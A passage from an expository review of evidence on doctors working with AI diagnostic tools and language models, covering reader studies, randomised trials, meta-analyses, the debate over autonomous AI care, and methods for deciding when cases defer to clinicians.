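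Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go either to the machine alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its advice, unless radiologists can learn to avoid the two errors.

### Choosing a radiation dose

Niraula, Cuneo and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of human–AI interaction in dynamic decision-making for precision oncology*, studied a cancer treatment decision that, unlike the reading of an X-ray, cannot be checked against the agreement of an expert panel. Doctors at two American institutions had to decide, midway through a patient's radiotherapy, how much radiation to give in each remaining session. A higher dose is more likely to control the tumour but also more likely to damage healthy tissue.

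Nine doctors each considered eight patients with lung cancer, and eight doctors each considered nine patients with liver cancer, for a total of 144 decisions. The doctors looked at the scans and the treatment plan and chose a dose. They then saw the dose recommended by a program called ARCliDS and its estimates of tumour control and complications at every possible dose, and chose again.

The evaluators changed 57% of the lung doses and 47% of the liver doses, usually towards the program's recommendation. The further their first choice was from the recommendation, the more they tended to change it. Two of the nine lung evaluators changed nothing. One of them explained that it was hard to have confidence in the advice because several high-quality trials had found no benefit from raising the dose. The same doctor did accept advice on the liver patients, in one case cutting the dose per session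 from 7 gray (the unit of radiation dose) to 4 after the program recommended 4.2.

The study cannot establish whether that cut was wise, because the patient's records show only what happened after the dose actually given, not after 4 gray or 7. The doctor remarked that the program predicted nearly the same tumour control at every dose, which suggests that a lower dose would spare the liver with little loss of tumour control. But treatment had controlled the tumour in 95 of the 99 liver patients in the program's data, so the program had few failures from which to learn when a dose is too low. The doctor may have spotted a real chance to avoid harm, or may have been misled by this gap in the training data.

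Without known correct answers, Niraula and colleagues scored decisions from 0 to 1 by multiplying the estimated chance of tumour control by the estimated chance of avoiding complications. Changing the dose raised the score of the liver decisions by 0.006 on average. For lung cancer, the average rose by 0.001 and the median fell by 0.001. The researchers see this as an overall improvement, which is too generous because the changes are tiny. The estimates also come from the program that gave the advice, so a doctor who followed a bad recommendation could still get a better score.

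About three quarters of the changed lung doses raised both the chance of tumour control and the risk of complications, while about three quarters of the changed liver doses lowered both. Whether either trade is an improvement depends partly on how the patient feels about the side effects.

The advice also made the doctors agree with each other slightly more. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, their score rose from 0.10 to 0.20 for lung doses and from 0.12 to 0.20 for liver doses, with wide margins of error. Doctors who all move towards the same program will agree more whether or not the program is right. They agreed so little without the advice that there was little consensus to measure the program against. The study shows that the advice influenced the doctors, but to test for augmentation, researchers would need to randomly assign patients to doses chosen with or without it and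 track their outcomes.

### A hundred experiments pooled

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments in many fields, published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured the performance of people alone, the machine alone and the two together.

Because the experiments used different scores, the authors converted each result to Hedges' g, which expresses a difference in standard deviations:

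g = (team's mean − comparison mean) / pooled standard deviation × (1 − 3 / (4 × df − 1))

The last factor corrects for a slight overestimate of the effect's size in small samples, and df is the total number of participants in the two groups minus 2. If a team averages 72 points and its better member averages 75, with a standard deviation of 10 and 20 participants in each group, the standardized difference is −0.30 before the correction and −0.29 after it.

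On average, the teams did worse than the better of their two members (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). They did better than people working alone, so the usual result was augmentation without synergy. The combination tended to beat both partners when the people were better than the machine, but tended to do worse than the machine when the machine was better. Teams showed losses on decision tasks, which include diagnosis, and did better on tasks that involved creating content.

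The medical results match this split. The endoscopists in Reverberi and colleagues' study performed better than their tool when each worked alone, and the endoscopists and tool together also did better than the tool alone. The dermatologists and most of the radiologists performed worse than their tools, and working with the tools they still did worse than the tools alone. A weaker human partner can still help, since the formula that combined the radiologists' estimates with CheXpert's did better than CheXpert alone, but people seldom managed such a combination themselves.

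The pooled figure describes older machines. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) point out in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that most of the experiments came before today's leading language models and often used simple classifiers. They also note that the results varied enormously. I², the share of the variation that reflects real differences between experiments instead of chance, was 97.7%. The average is therefore a poor forecast for any particular clinic. If newer machines are more often the stronger partner, the split suggests that synergy will become harder to achieve unless people also get better at using them.

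The 2026 reply *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the 74 studies behind the meta-analysis and found that most had neglected features that help people learn, such as telling them whether their answers were right. Studies that gave this feedback showed somewhat more synergy. Explanations were associated with positive synergy when people also got feedback and with negative synergy when they didn't, perhaps because feedback let them find out when a persuasive explanation was wrong. These comparisons are between studies that differ in many other ways, and the paper calls for experiments that vary feedback directly.

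### What stored cases leave out

Half the lesions in the melanoma study were melanomas, a much higher share than a dermatologist would see in ordinary practice. Researchers enrich their case sets because they would otherwise need thousands of images to include enough cancers, but enrichment changes how often a positive or negative result is right. If a program has a sensitivity and specificity of 81% and half the lesions are melanomas, 81% of the lesions it flags are cancers, so a dermatologist who dismisses a flag is usually wrong. If only 5% of the lesions are melanomas, 18% of the flagged ones are cancers, and a dermatologist who dismisses a flag is usually right. A reader study can therefore make clinicians' overrides of positive results look worse than they would in a clinic, and their overrides of negative results look better.

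The clinicians also had no patient in front of them. In the X-ray experiment, teams trailed the machine by less when the radiologists had the clinical history, in both designs Khosravi and Huo analysed. The differences are within the margin of error, but their direction is what one would expect if the human's main advantage is extra information. A dermatologist who can ask whether a mole has changed, and compare it with the patient's other moles, can contribute more than one looking at a single photograph.

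The decisions in these experiments also had no real consequences for anyone. The dermatologists could answer "melanoma", "nevus (leave in)" or "nevus (excise)", where a nevus is a mole. Chanda and colleagues counted "nevus (excise)" as wrong if the lesion was a melanoma, although in practice a surgeon would have removed the cancer. Some of the errors would therefore have done the patient little harm. Agarwal and colleagues offered some radiologists a $120 bonus for accuracy, which made no significant difference, but a bonus is a weak substitute for responsibility for a patient. Niraula and colleagues cite a study by McIntosh and colleagues in which medical professionals behaved more conservatively when treating current patients than when judging past cases.

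Finally, the participants had little time to learn how their machine behaved. Each dermatologist saw its advice on 15 images per session, whereas the freestyle chess winners knew in detail where their engines went wrong. Over a longer period, working radiologists do change how they respond to a program's advice. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 of them as a hospital system introduced a program that detects blood clots in the lungs. At first the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it flagged, and by the second year they rejected 12%. They may have learned when to trust the program, or they may have stopped checking it so carefully, and the fall in rejections alone doesn't show which.

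## Randomised trials of doctors using language models

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can read a description of a whole case and answer questions about it, unlike the narrow programs in those reader studies. A doctor can ask what else would explain a fever, or what counts against pneumonia, which should make it easier to notice when the model is wrong. Researchers began testing this in randomised trials in late 2023, using OpenAI's GPT-4.

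### GPT-4 and diagnosis, 2023

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly assigned 50 American doctors to use either their usual reference sources alone or those sources plus GPT-4. The trial ran from 29 November to 29 December 2023, and each doctor had an hour to work through up to six written cases. The cases came from real patients and had never been published, so they could not have been in GPT-4's training data.

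For each case, the doctors named three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed next steps. Graders who did not know which group an answer came from marked it roughly as follows. (The total is calculated from the published rules and fits the reported percentages.)

| Part of the answer | Maximum points |
|---|---|
| Three plausible diagnoses | 3 |
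| Findings that support each diagnosis | 6 |
| Findings that count against each diagnosis | 6 |
| Final diagnosis | 2 |
| Next steps | 2 |
| Total | 19 |

Doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and those without it had a median of 74%. After adjustment, the difference was 2 points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). The researchers also ran GPT-4 alone on each case three times, and its median score was 92%.

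On this scale, 76% is 14.5 points and 92% is 17.5. Since the final diagnosis is worth only 2 points, a doctor could reach the right answer and still trail GPT-4 by three points because she wrote down few findings against the alternatives. Goh and colleagues chose the grid to measure reasoning as well as the answer. But it favours a program that can write at length in seconds, and some of the gap may reflect more thorough written answers. The 92% comes from 18 answers to six cases. GPT-4's estimated lead over the doctors without it was 16 percentage points, with an interval from 2 to 30.

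*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, points out that the trial's interval rules out a large benefit from GPT-4 but not a modest one. The odds of a correct final diagnosis were 1.4 times as high with GPT-4, but the interval for that estimate ran from 0.7 to 2.8.

Goh and colleagues suggest that the gap between GPT-4 alone and the doctors using it came partly from prompting, the way a user words a request. The researchers refined their prompt over several rounds and pasted in the whole case with its questions. The doctors got no training, and 9 of the 25 in the GPT-4 group had used it at most once before, so they probably weren't getting the answers that scored 92%. *Augmentation or erosion?* lists two further explanations, that doctors stuck to their first idea and that they dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it, and notes that the trial tested none of the three. Stanford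 HAI's *Doctors Receptive to AI Collaboration in Simulated Clinical Case without Introducing Bias*, however, describes an earlier experiment, using videos of actors describing chest pain, in which 50 doctors willingly changed their decisions after seeing a model's advice. The gap prompted *From Tool to Teammate*, a trial that compared having the doctor give the first opinion with having the model give it.

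### One management trial with several reports

A second trial dealt with management, meaning which tests to order, whether to treat and how to follow up. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) posted the results in August as a preprint, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*. The journal version, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, appeared in Nature Medicine in February 2025, and reviews were still describing this same trial in 2026. The preprint and the article share a registration number (NCT06208423), dates, 92 doctors and results. There are therefore two trials by this group to count here, one on diagnosis and one on management.

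From 30 November 2023 to 21 April 2024, 46 doctors used GPT-4 and 46 used conventional resources to work on up to five cases each. They received each case in stages and could not change earlier answers. In one case, a scan had found a 2 cm lump in a patient's lung by accident. An immediate biopsy might be right for a patient who is unlikely to come back, while repeat scans might be right for one with a short life expectancy. So a panel of five experts drew up a long list of reasonable answers for each case, and doctors earned points for each one they gave, with no score counting as a pass or a fail.

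Doctors with GPT-4 averaged 43.0%, doctors without it 35.7%, and GPT-4 alone 43.7%. Having GPT-4 raised doctors' scores by an adjusted 6.5 points (2.7 to 10.2), which is clear augmentation. The difference between the assisted doctors and GPT-4 alone was −0.9 points (−9.0 to 7.2), so the trial can't distinguish modest synergy from a modest loss. A news report, Medical Economics' *AI chatbots enhance physician decision-making, but don’t replace it*, says both that the teams and the chatbot were equal and that the teams did better, but the published scores support only the first claim.

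The assisted doctors took about two minutes longer per case and wrote more. Wrong answers lost no points, so a longer answer had more chances to score. When the researchers adjusted for length, the gain fell from 6.5 to 3.7 points (0.7 to 6.7). GPT-4 helped the doctors think of more good options but apparently did not help them avoid dangerous ones, since the researchers rated the potential for harm as severe in 7.7% of answers with GPT-4 and 7.5% without it.

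The two trials don't establish that GPT-4 helps doctors with management but not with diagnosis. The doctors' gains, 2 points in the diagnosis trial and 6.5 points in the management trial, have overlapping intervals. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, another 2026 review, warns that the tasks, the information, the scoring or the way the doctors used the model could all explain the contrast. The trials differed more in GPT-4's own lead over unaided doctors, which was 16 points for diagnosis and only about 7 for management.

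### Trials with other and newer models

Two other studies allow the same three-way comparison. McDuff and colleagues (posted in 2023, published in Nature in 2025) gave 20 internists 302 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, with or without a version of Google's PaLM 2 adapted for diagnosis. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a comment in Nature Medicine, collects their results with others. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, August 2026) reports on 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries who answered multiple-choice questions. The doctors answered alone, saw an answer from a program called CORA with links to its sources, and could then change their own. CORA, which ran on Meta's Llama 4 Scout in this study, looks up guidelines, textbooks and case reports before it answers.

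| Study | Model | Doctors alone | Doctors with model | Model alone | Share of model's lead recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, Goh | GPT-4, 2023 | 74% | 76% | 92% | 11% |
| Management, Goh | GPT-4, 2023–24 | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% | 91% |
| Difficult published cases, McDuff | adapted PaLM 2, posted 2023 | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% | 50% |
| Dermatology questions, Chanda | Llama 4 Scout, reported 2026 | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% | 71% |

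The scores measure different things, so they can only be compared within a row. The last column is calculated from the other figures. In all four rows, doctors alone scored lowest and the model alone scored highest, although the first gain and the second shortfall could be due to chance.

CORA's accuracy of 87.5% also has to be calculated. The doctors' first answers were wrong in 215 of 736 decisions, and CORA was right in 171 of those. Their first answers were right in the other 521, where CORA was wrong in 48 and right in 473. CORA was therefore right in 171 + 473 = 644 decisions, and the doctors' final answers were right in 608.

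Most of the 36 lost answers come from doctors overriding correct advice. They failed to adopt correct advice 61 times and kept a correct answer against wrong advice 31 times, a net loss of 30. In the other six cases, doctor and program had both been right and the doctor changed her answer anyway. Chanda and colleagues describe the doctors' reliance as appropriate on the whole, because they took good advice and resisted bad advice about equally often (64% and 65% of the time). But advice that contradicted the doctor was right more than three times as often as it was wrong, so the doctors would have had to accept good advice more often to match the program.

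The links to sources had a mixed effect. When CORA was right and the doctor had been wrong, doctors switched to CORA's answer 77% of the time if they judged that a source supported it, and 34% of the time if they didn't. When CORA was wrong and the doctor had been right, doctors kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if they saw no support for CORA's answer in the sources, but in only 8 of 23 if they did. These numbers are small, and doctors rated the sources themselves, so a doctor who already doubted her answer may have been readier both to see support and to switch. An experiment would have to assign good and misleading citations at random to separate the effect of the sources from the effect of prior doubt.

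The most recent model in a randomised comparison is GPT-5.4, which OpenAI has since replaced. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) posted *First, do NOHARM*, a paper describing a safety test for medical advice, in December 2025 and extended it in 2026 with a study of 101 fully trained generalists. The 100 cases are altered versions of real written requests from primary care doctors to specialists at Stanford. In April 2026, each generalist wrote plans for six cases: two with no AI, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked.

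Specialists had rated thousands of possible actions as appropriate, uncertain or inappropriate. A plan's score, called F1, combines precision (the share of its recommendations that are appropriate) with recall (the share of appropriate actions that it includes):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A plan with 90% precision and 50% recall scores 64%. Actions have a weight of 1, 8 or 24, depending on whether getting them wrong could do mild, moderate or severe harm.

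Doctors scored higher with GPT-5.4, or with a free choice of tools, than without AI, but still lower than many models working alone. When they used AI, they exchanged an average of only 1.8 messages with it and often left out its good recommendations. Wu and colleagues calculate that if the doctors had added everything GPT-5.4 recommended to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than both the doctors' plans and GPT-5.4 "as used".

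That is evidence that the doctors knew things the model had not mentioned. It is weaker evidence that they could beat the model at its best, because GPT-5.4 may have given less in a two-message chat than it would have with the researchers' own prompt. The doctor would also not need to judge when to trust the machine, because the improvement comes from accepting everything it suggests. A hospital could get the same improvement by merging separate lists from the doctor and the model, much as Zöller and colleagues merged diagnoses.

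### What the pooled evidence adds

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, searched for studies comparing clinicians with and without language models up to 28 June 2025. Ten peer-reviewed studies qualified, and the researchers used three preprints only to check how robust the results were. Few of the ten measured the same thing:

| Outcome | Studies pooled | Effect of adding a model | 95% confidence interval |
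|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of diagnosis or interpretation | 2 | 1.59 times as high | 0.08 to 32.74 times |
| Combined diagnosis and management score | 2 | +4.88 points | +0.65 to +9.12 |
| Time | 3 | +0.4 minutes | −4.18 to +4.97 |

The accuracy result is compatible with almost anything. The score result looks firmer, but the two studies behind it are almost certainly the two trials by Goh and colleagues. A standard random-effects calculation, which weights studies by their precision and allows for real differences between them, gives the diagnosis trial 36% of the weight and the management trial 64%:

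0.36 × 2 + 0.64 × 6.5 = 4.88

The same calculation reproduces the published confidence interval and the prediction interval of −31.65 to 41.42 points, the range in which the effect in a new setting would probably fall. The prediction interval is so wide because two studies provide very little information about how much results vary between settings. The pooled figure therefore summarises two trials with GPT-4 and does not add independent support for them.

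Wang and colleagues also found that language models improved the quality of clinical documents, but factual error rates remained at about 26–36%. In studies with a third, model-only arm, clinicians using a model did not consistently do better than the model alone. The meta-analysis's search ended before the trials with Llama 4 and GPT-5.4, so it can't show whether newer models produce different results.

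### The case against a supervising doctor

In the August 2026 JAMA essay *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist and former White House health adviser, and three co-authors argue that a doctor's oversight may make AI's results worse. They dispute the view that a doctor with AI will provide the best care and AI alone a cheap substitute. They expect AI alone to do better at five tasks: taking a history, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing according to guidelines and managing chronic disease.

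Simple arithmetic supports the argument more strongly than any single study does. Suppose that, on a yes-or-no question, a doctor is right about 70% of 1,000 patients and a model about 90%, with independent errors. The doctor will be right where the model is wrong for 70 patients, and the reverse will be true for 270. Even if she corrects all 70 of the model's errors, she will do worse than the model alone if she wrongly overrules it for 71 of those 270. If the model's accuracy rises to 98%, she can correct at most 14 errors, and wrongly overruling it for 15 of 294 patients would outweigh that. If the doctor and the model tended to make the same errors, she could correct even fewer.

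Emanuel and colleagues give reasons to doubt that doctors can be this selective. According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), they cite research in which about three quarters of studies found algorithm aversion, people's tendency to discount a machine's advice even when they know it is more accurate, and in which experts showed it most strongly. They add that doctors who rely on AI may lose the skills they need to check it, as seems to have happened to some endoscopists. They also cite the pooled experiments of Vaccaro and colleagues, in which teams did worse than the machine alone when the machine was better than the human, and a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which teams did no better than AI alone. The review shows only a lack of benefit, which is not enough to support the essay's argument.

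The models' scores have risen quickly. Brodeur and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1, a "reasoning" model that works through a problem at length before answering, in a Science paper that *New study suggests AI is starting to outperform doctors* (Sze, 2026) dates to 30 April 2026. The Nature Medicine comment reports that o1 scored 97% for diagnosis, compared with 74% for doctors, and 89% for management, compared with 34%. The doctors' figures match the median scores of the unaided groups in the two trials by Goh and colleagues, so Brodeur's group seems to have reused those cases. If so, o1, which is no longer a current model, would score far above the assisted doctors who matched GPT-4 at about 43%.

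The evidence is limited because most of the trials tested doctors' access to a model, not their supervision of one. The doctors in Goh's trials wrote their own answers with a chatbot at hand and never saw the model's answers that scored 92%. A doctor who reviews a finished plan might change less of it and lose less accuracy. The CORA study comes closer to testing supervision, because each doctor had to accept or reject the program's answer. The doctors lowered its accuracy from 87.5% to 82.6%, which supports the essay, but only for exam-style questions with no patient present.

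The selection of studies is also open to criticism. epocrates reports that Emanuel and colleagues set aside a meta-analysis of 83 studies that showed no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of them used older versions of ChatGPT, while relying on the GPT-4 trial themselves. These choices are more consistent than they sound, because if an old model beat doctors, a better one probably would too, whereas an old model's failure is weak evidence about its successors. But it doesn't follow that doctors will use a better model equally badly. Many comparisons also involve very few doctors. *Performance Gains of LLMs With Humans in a World of LLMs* (McCullum, Agassi and colleagues, 2025) sampled the literature and found that nearly 80% of studies comparing models with experts used fewer than ten experts, and half used one or two. Two of the essay's four authors have commercial interests in its conclusion,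 as one runs an AI clinic company and the other has invested in that company and in OpenAI.

The essay makes an exception for radiology, where its authors think AI alone has not reliably beaten doctors. Its claim compares doctors using a model with the model alone. In the trials above, doctors with a model scored at least as well as doctors without one, so the claim gives a doctor who has to make the decision no reason to avoid the model.

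### History and examination

A common reply is that in written cases somebody has already done the hardest work by asking the right questions, examining the patient and leaving out most of what didn't matter. Goh and colleagues made this point about their own trial and warned against reading its results as support for diagnosis without a doctor.

Recent studies have removed parts of that help. The table gives results that the Nature Medicine comment collects for models working alone.

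| Material | Model and year of publication | Measure | Doctors | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 159 text consultations with actors | adapted PaLM 2, 2025 | first diagnosis right | 66% | 78% |
| Text consultations with actors, skin photographs and heart tracings | Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2026 | right diagnosis in top three | 68% | 80% |
| 100 scenarios over several visits, with actors | adapted Gemini 1.5 Flash, 2026 | first plan appropriate | 72% | 95% |
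| 76 real emergency cases, at triage | o1, 2026 | diagnosis exact or very close | 55.3% | 67.1% |
| 311 cases from hospital records | GPT-4o and o1-preview, 2026 | diagnosis right | 78.1% | 87.8% |

The first three rows are Google studies in which the model had to ask the questions itself. They largely answer the claim that a language model can't take a history, at least when the patient is an actor who types. The doctors also had to type, which they rarely do with patients, and couldn't hear the patient's tone of voice or see their facial expressions. The third study, *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, by Liévin and colleagues, tested the model over several visits because, besides taking a history, doctors must choose tests, agree on a plan that the patient will accept, and revise it as the disease develops.

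The last two rows are based on real patients. In the emergency study, o1 used the text of the records but no images. At triage, the first assessment on arrival, it led by about nine cases out of 76. In the hospital study, by Ferber and colleagues, the program had to decide which tests to request. It requested 53.5% of the relevant procedures, compared with 38.3% for the doctors. But another program played the patient, using text from discharge summaries, which doctors write after making a diagnosis, so its answers were probably clearer than a real patient's would be.

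So the reply is now much weaker for history-taking, but not for examination. No model in these studies felt an abdomen or noticed that a patient who denied being breathless couldn't finish a sentence. Someone still has to examine the patient and record the findings, though that person need not make the diagnosis.

### Rare, grave errors

A model with a better average could still be more dangerous if its few errors are worse. Wu and colleagues tested this most directly by counting how often a model's advice could cause severe harm if someone followed it as a complete plan. The rate ranged from 2.9% to 24.6% of cases across models, and was lowest for medical tools that look up references before answering. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to order a critical test.

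Even the best rate is about one case in 34, far too high for a program that nobody checks. Having a doctor check the program may not solve this, because an omission is harder to spot than a wrong dose when nothing on the page looks wrong. In the study with GPT-5.4, assisted doctors scored below many models even when severe errors counted 24 times as heavily as mild ones. Wu and colleagues also found that a second model could reduce the harm in the first one's advice if the final reviewer was strong.

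A language model graded the plans, and it often marked an action as missing if a plan only implied it. Many of the omissions it counted concerned counselling and follow-up, which a busy doctor may do without writing down. The test is also too small to detect very rare severe errors. If a model made no severe errors in 100 independent cases, its true rate could still be about 3%, and rates a thousand times lower would matter to a clinic network that sees a million patients a year. The studies can't yet show whether doctors or models make fewer of these rare errors.

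Sumant Ranji, a doctor at the University of California, San Francisco, and one of Wu's co-authors, raises a related objection in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*. He argues that hospitals have often improved steps in care, such as choosing the right test or naming the right disease, without making patients healthier. He cites a trial in Kenyan clinics in which a language model improved the recorded diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failure. His objection applies equally to the evidence for assisted doctors, since the trials by Goh, Chanda and Wu scored answers rather than patients' health.

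### Someone has to answer for it

In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, replies that doctors "have to be in the loop" because this is "the delivery of health care to people". He asks whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency room.

Part of this is a prediction about accuracy, and the emergency cases above are evidence against it. The other part is about responsibility, which accuracy scores cannot settle. Emanuel and colleagues accept that current rules on liability and payment assume a human clinician. If a program misses a heart attack, the family needs someone who can explain the decision, compensate them and change the system. The studies of models working alone used actors or old patient records, so nobody had to take on these responsibilities.

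A hospital could make a named doctor answerable for a program without expecting her to overrule it patient by patient. She would choose the program, decide which patients it may handle, and audit its results, as a laboratory director answers for blood tests without repeating each one. Wu and colleagues expect health systems to move in this direction, partly because no doctor can carefully review the volume of advice that models produce. If the hospital requires a doctor to sign off on every case, she needs enough time and information to find the errors. Otherwise, she will be blamed for decisions she had little chance of improving.

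## Deciding which cases go to the clinician, the machine or both

A doctor who is responsible for a program's work but does not check every case has to decide in advance what the program may do by itself. Such an arrangement is a form of shared control, in which human and machine each have part of the authority over a decision or action. A hospital can divide that authority by function, for example by letting the program analyse a scan and the clinician choose the treatment. It can also divide the authority by patient, so that the program decides some cases and the clinician the rest.

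### Levels and stages of automation

The best-known scheme for dividing control comes from undersea robotics. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the remote control of underwater vehicles at a time when nobody could build a robot that did such work unaided. They were therefore interested in the steps between manual and fully automatic control. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, give the ten levels in the condensed form that most later writers use. Slightly reworded, they are:

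| Level | What the machine does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always reports what it did |
| 8 | Acts, and reports only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and reports only when its own rules call for it |
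| 10 | Acts and disregards the person |

The dermatologists who saw a program's diagnosis before giving their own worked at level 4. At level 6, a program might wait ten minutes and then send a prescription to the pharmacy unless a doctor stopped it. The delay protects the patient only if a doctor is watching.

One number can't describe a program that does part of a job alone and leaves another part entirely to people. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore set a level separately for each of four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. ARCliDS, the program that recommended radiation doses to cancer doctors, would sit roughly here:

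| Function | Division of work | Level of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering | Staff scan the patient and draw up the treatment plan | Low |
| Analysing | The program estimates tumour control and complications at every dose | High |
| Choosing | The program recommends one dose and the doctor decides | 4 |
| Acting | The doctor orders the treatment | 1 |

Johnson and colleagues think designers have relied too heavily on the levels. The original table covered only "a single elemental decisive step", but later writers applied it to whole jobs. A higher level also doesn't always mean that the machine has more influence. A program that shows an oncologist three treatments is at level 3, below one that shows every treatment and recommends the best. But the first program may influence her choice more if she can't see what it left out. A hospital can use the levels to describe an arrangement,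 but not to work out which arrangement will give patients the best results.

### Deferral, step by step

A hospital that picks one level for each function usually applies it to all patients. Deferral varies the level from patient to patient, because the machine decides some cases and passes the rest to a human. The simplest version has four steps:

1. The program estimates the patient's chance of disease.
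2. The estimate also serves as a measure of confidence. An estimate of 3% or 97% is confident, and one of 45% is not.
3. The hospital sets a threshold, such as 90% confidence. At or above it, the program's answer stands.
4. Below it, the clinician decides.

Suppose the program is confident about 800 of 1,000 patients and doubtful about the other 200. (The figures are invented.)

| | Patients | Machine right | Clinician right | Deferral right |
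|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident cases | 800 | 768 (96%) | 688 (86%) | 768 |
| Doubtful cases | 200 | 132 (66%) | 162 (81%) | 162 |
| All cases | 1,000 | 900 (90%) | 850 (85%) | 930 (93%) |

Deferral beats both partners here, although the clinician is less accurate overall and sees only a fifth of the patients. She also never has to judge when to overrule the machine, which clinicians in the reader studies often did badly. The gain over the machine is

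share of cases passed on × (clinician's accuracy on them − machine's accuracy on them)

which is 0.2 × (81% − 66%) = 3 percentage points.

That gain disappears if the doubtful cases are just as hard for the clinician. If she gets 66% of them right, deferral is 90% accurate, the same as the machine alone, even though the hospital has paid for 200 readings. If she gets 60% right, accuracy falls to 88.8%.

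Deferral also depends on the machine's confidence being well calibrated. If the machine is overconfident and half of the doubtful cases exceed the threshold, the clinician sees only the other 100, and deferral gets 915 cases right instead of 930. The hospital could fix this by raising the threshold, as long as the doubtful cases still have lower confidence than the rest. If confidence is unrelated to accuracy, no threshold will help. The 200 cases sent to the clinician are then a random sample, and the clinician is right on 85% of them, while the machine would have been right on 90%. Deferral gets 890 cases right, ten fewer than the machine alone.

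### Training a machine around its partner

A threshold on the machine's confidence ignores the clinician's ability, so low-confidence cases go to her even when she is likely to do worse than the machine. According to Campagner and colleagues, Madras and colleagues were among the first to analyse how deferral affects a human and a machine working together. This line of work aims to have the machine learn from the clinician's record as well as its own.

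Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, showed how to train the diagnosis and the deferral together, using past cases with known answers and the expert's decision on each. The program spreads 100% of its probability over the possible diagnoses and one extra answer, "defer". Training then tries to make this penalty as small as possible on average:

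penalty = −log(probability given to the correct diagnosis) − E × log(probability given to "defer")

E is 1 if the expert got the case right and 0 if not. Suppose that, among lesions the program can't tell apart, 60% are melanomas and 40% are moles, and the dermatologist classifies 80% of them correctly. The average penalty is lowest when the program gives "melanoma", "mole" and "defer" probabilities in the ratio 60 : 40 : 80, or 33%, 22% and 44%. "Defer" has the largest share, so the dermatologist decides. If she classified only 50% of these lesions correctly, the ratio would be 60 : 40 : 50 and the program would answer "melanoma". The program therefore defers when the expert is more likely to be right than the program's best answer is.

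The word "consistent" in the title refers to this guarantee, which holds only if the program has enough data and a model flexible enough to reach the lowest penalty. Training both parts together can also, in principle, let a program of limited capacity concentrate on the patients the expert gets wrong.

A clinician's time also costs money. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) describes a version in which deferring incurs a fixed loss of β, plus α if the expert is wrong. With α = 1, β = 0.05 and a loss of 1 when the machine is wrong, the best rule defers only if the expert's chance of being right is more than five percentage points higher than the machine's.

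### CoDoC

Most hospitals can't retrain the programs they use because regulators or manufacturers forbid changes. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues built CoDoC for this situation, mostly at Google and DeepMind, and describe it in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (2022). CoDoC is separate from the diagnostic program and receives only its score. To set it up, a hospital needs the program's score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis for each of a set of past patients.

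CoDoC uses these records to compare the clinician with the program at each score. Suppose the program classifies patients as ill if they score above 50%. Among patients who score 40%, it misses everyone who is ill but raises no false alarms. If clinicians correctly identify 70% of the ill patients with this score and 90% of the healthy ones, deferring to them would catch 70% of the ill patients the program misses at this score, but raise false alarms for 10% of the healthy ones. The hospital decides how to weigh sensitivity against specificity, and CoDoC defers to the clinician at the scores where the clinician does better under that weighting.

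With few patients, the raw records have gaps, and many thresholds fit them equally well. CoDoC smooths the records, so patients with nearby scores also count. Smoothing made little difference with large sets of records, but it worked better than a plain search for thresholds when there were fewer than 1,000 records.

Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on stored mammograms from Britain and the United States, and on chest X-rays from tuberculosis screening in Bangladesh. Each pair of figures in the table is sensitivity and specificity.

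| Test | CoDoC | Clinicians alone | Program alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, defers to first reader, set for sensitivity | 72.6% / 91.8% | 62.7% / 92.8% | 64.9% / 93.9% |
| UK, defers to first reader, set for specificity | 64.4% / 96.5% | 62.7% / 92.8% | 64.9% / 93.9% |
| UK, defers to double reading, set for specificity | 68.3% / 96.9% | 67.6% / 96.1% | 64.9% / 93.9% |
| New York, defers to one radiologist | 96.7% / 90.9% | 96.7% / 84.5% | 86.7% / 70.0% |
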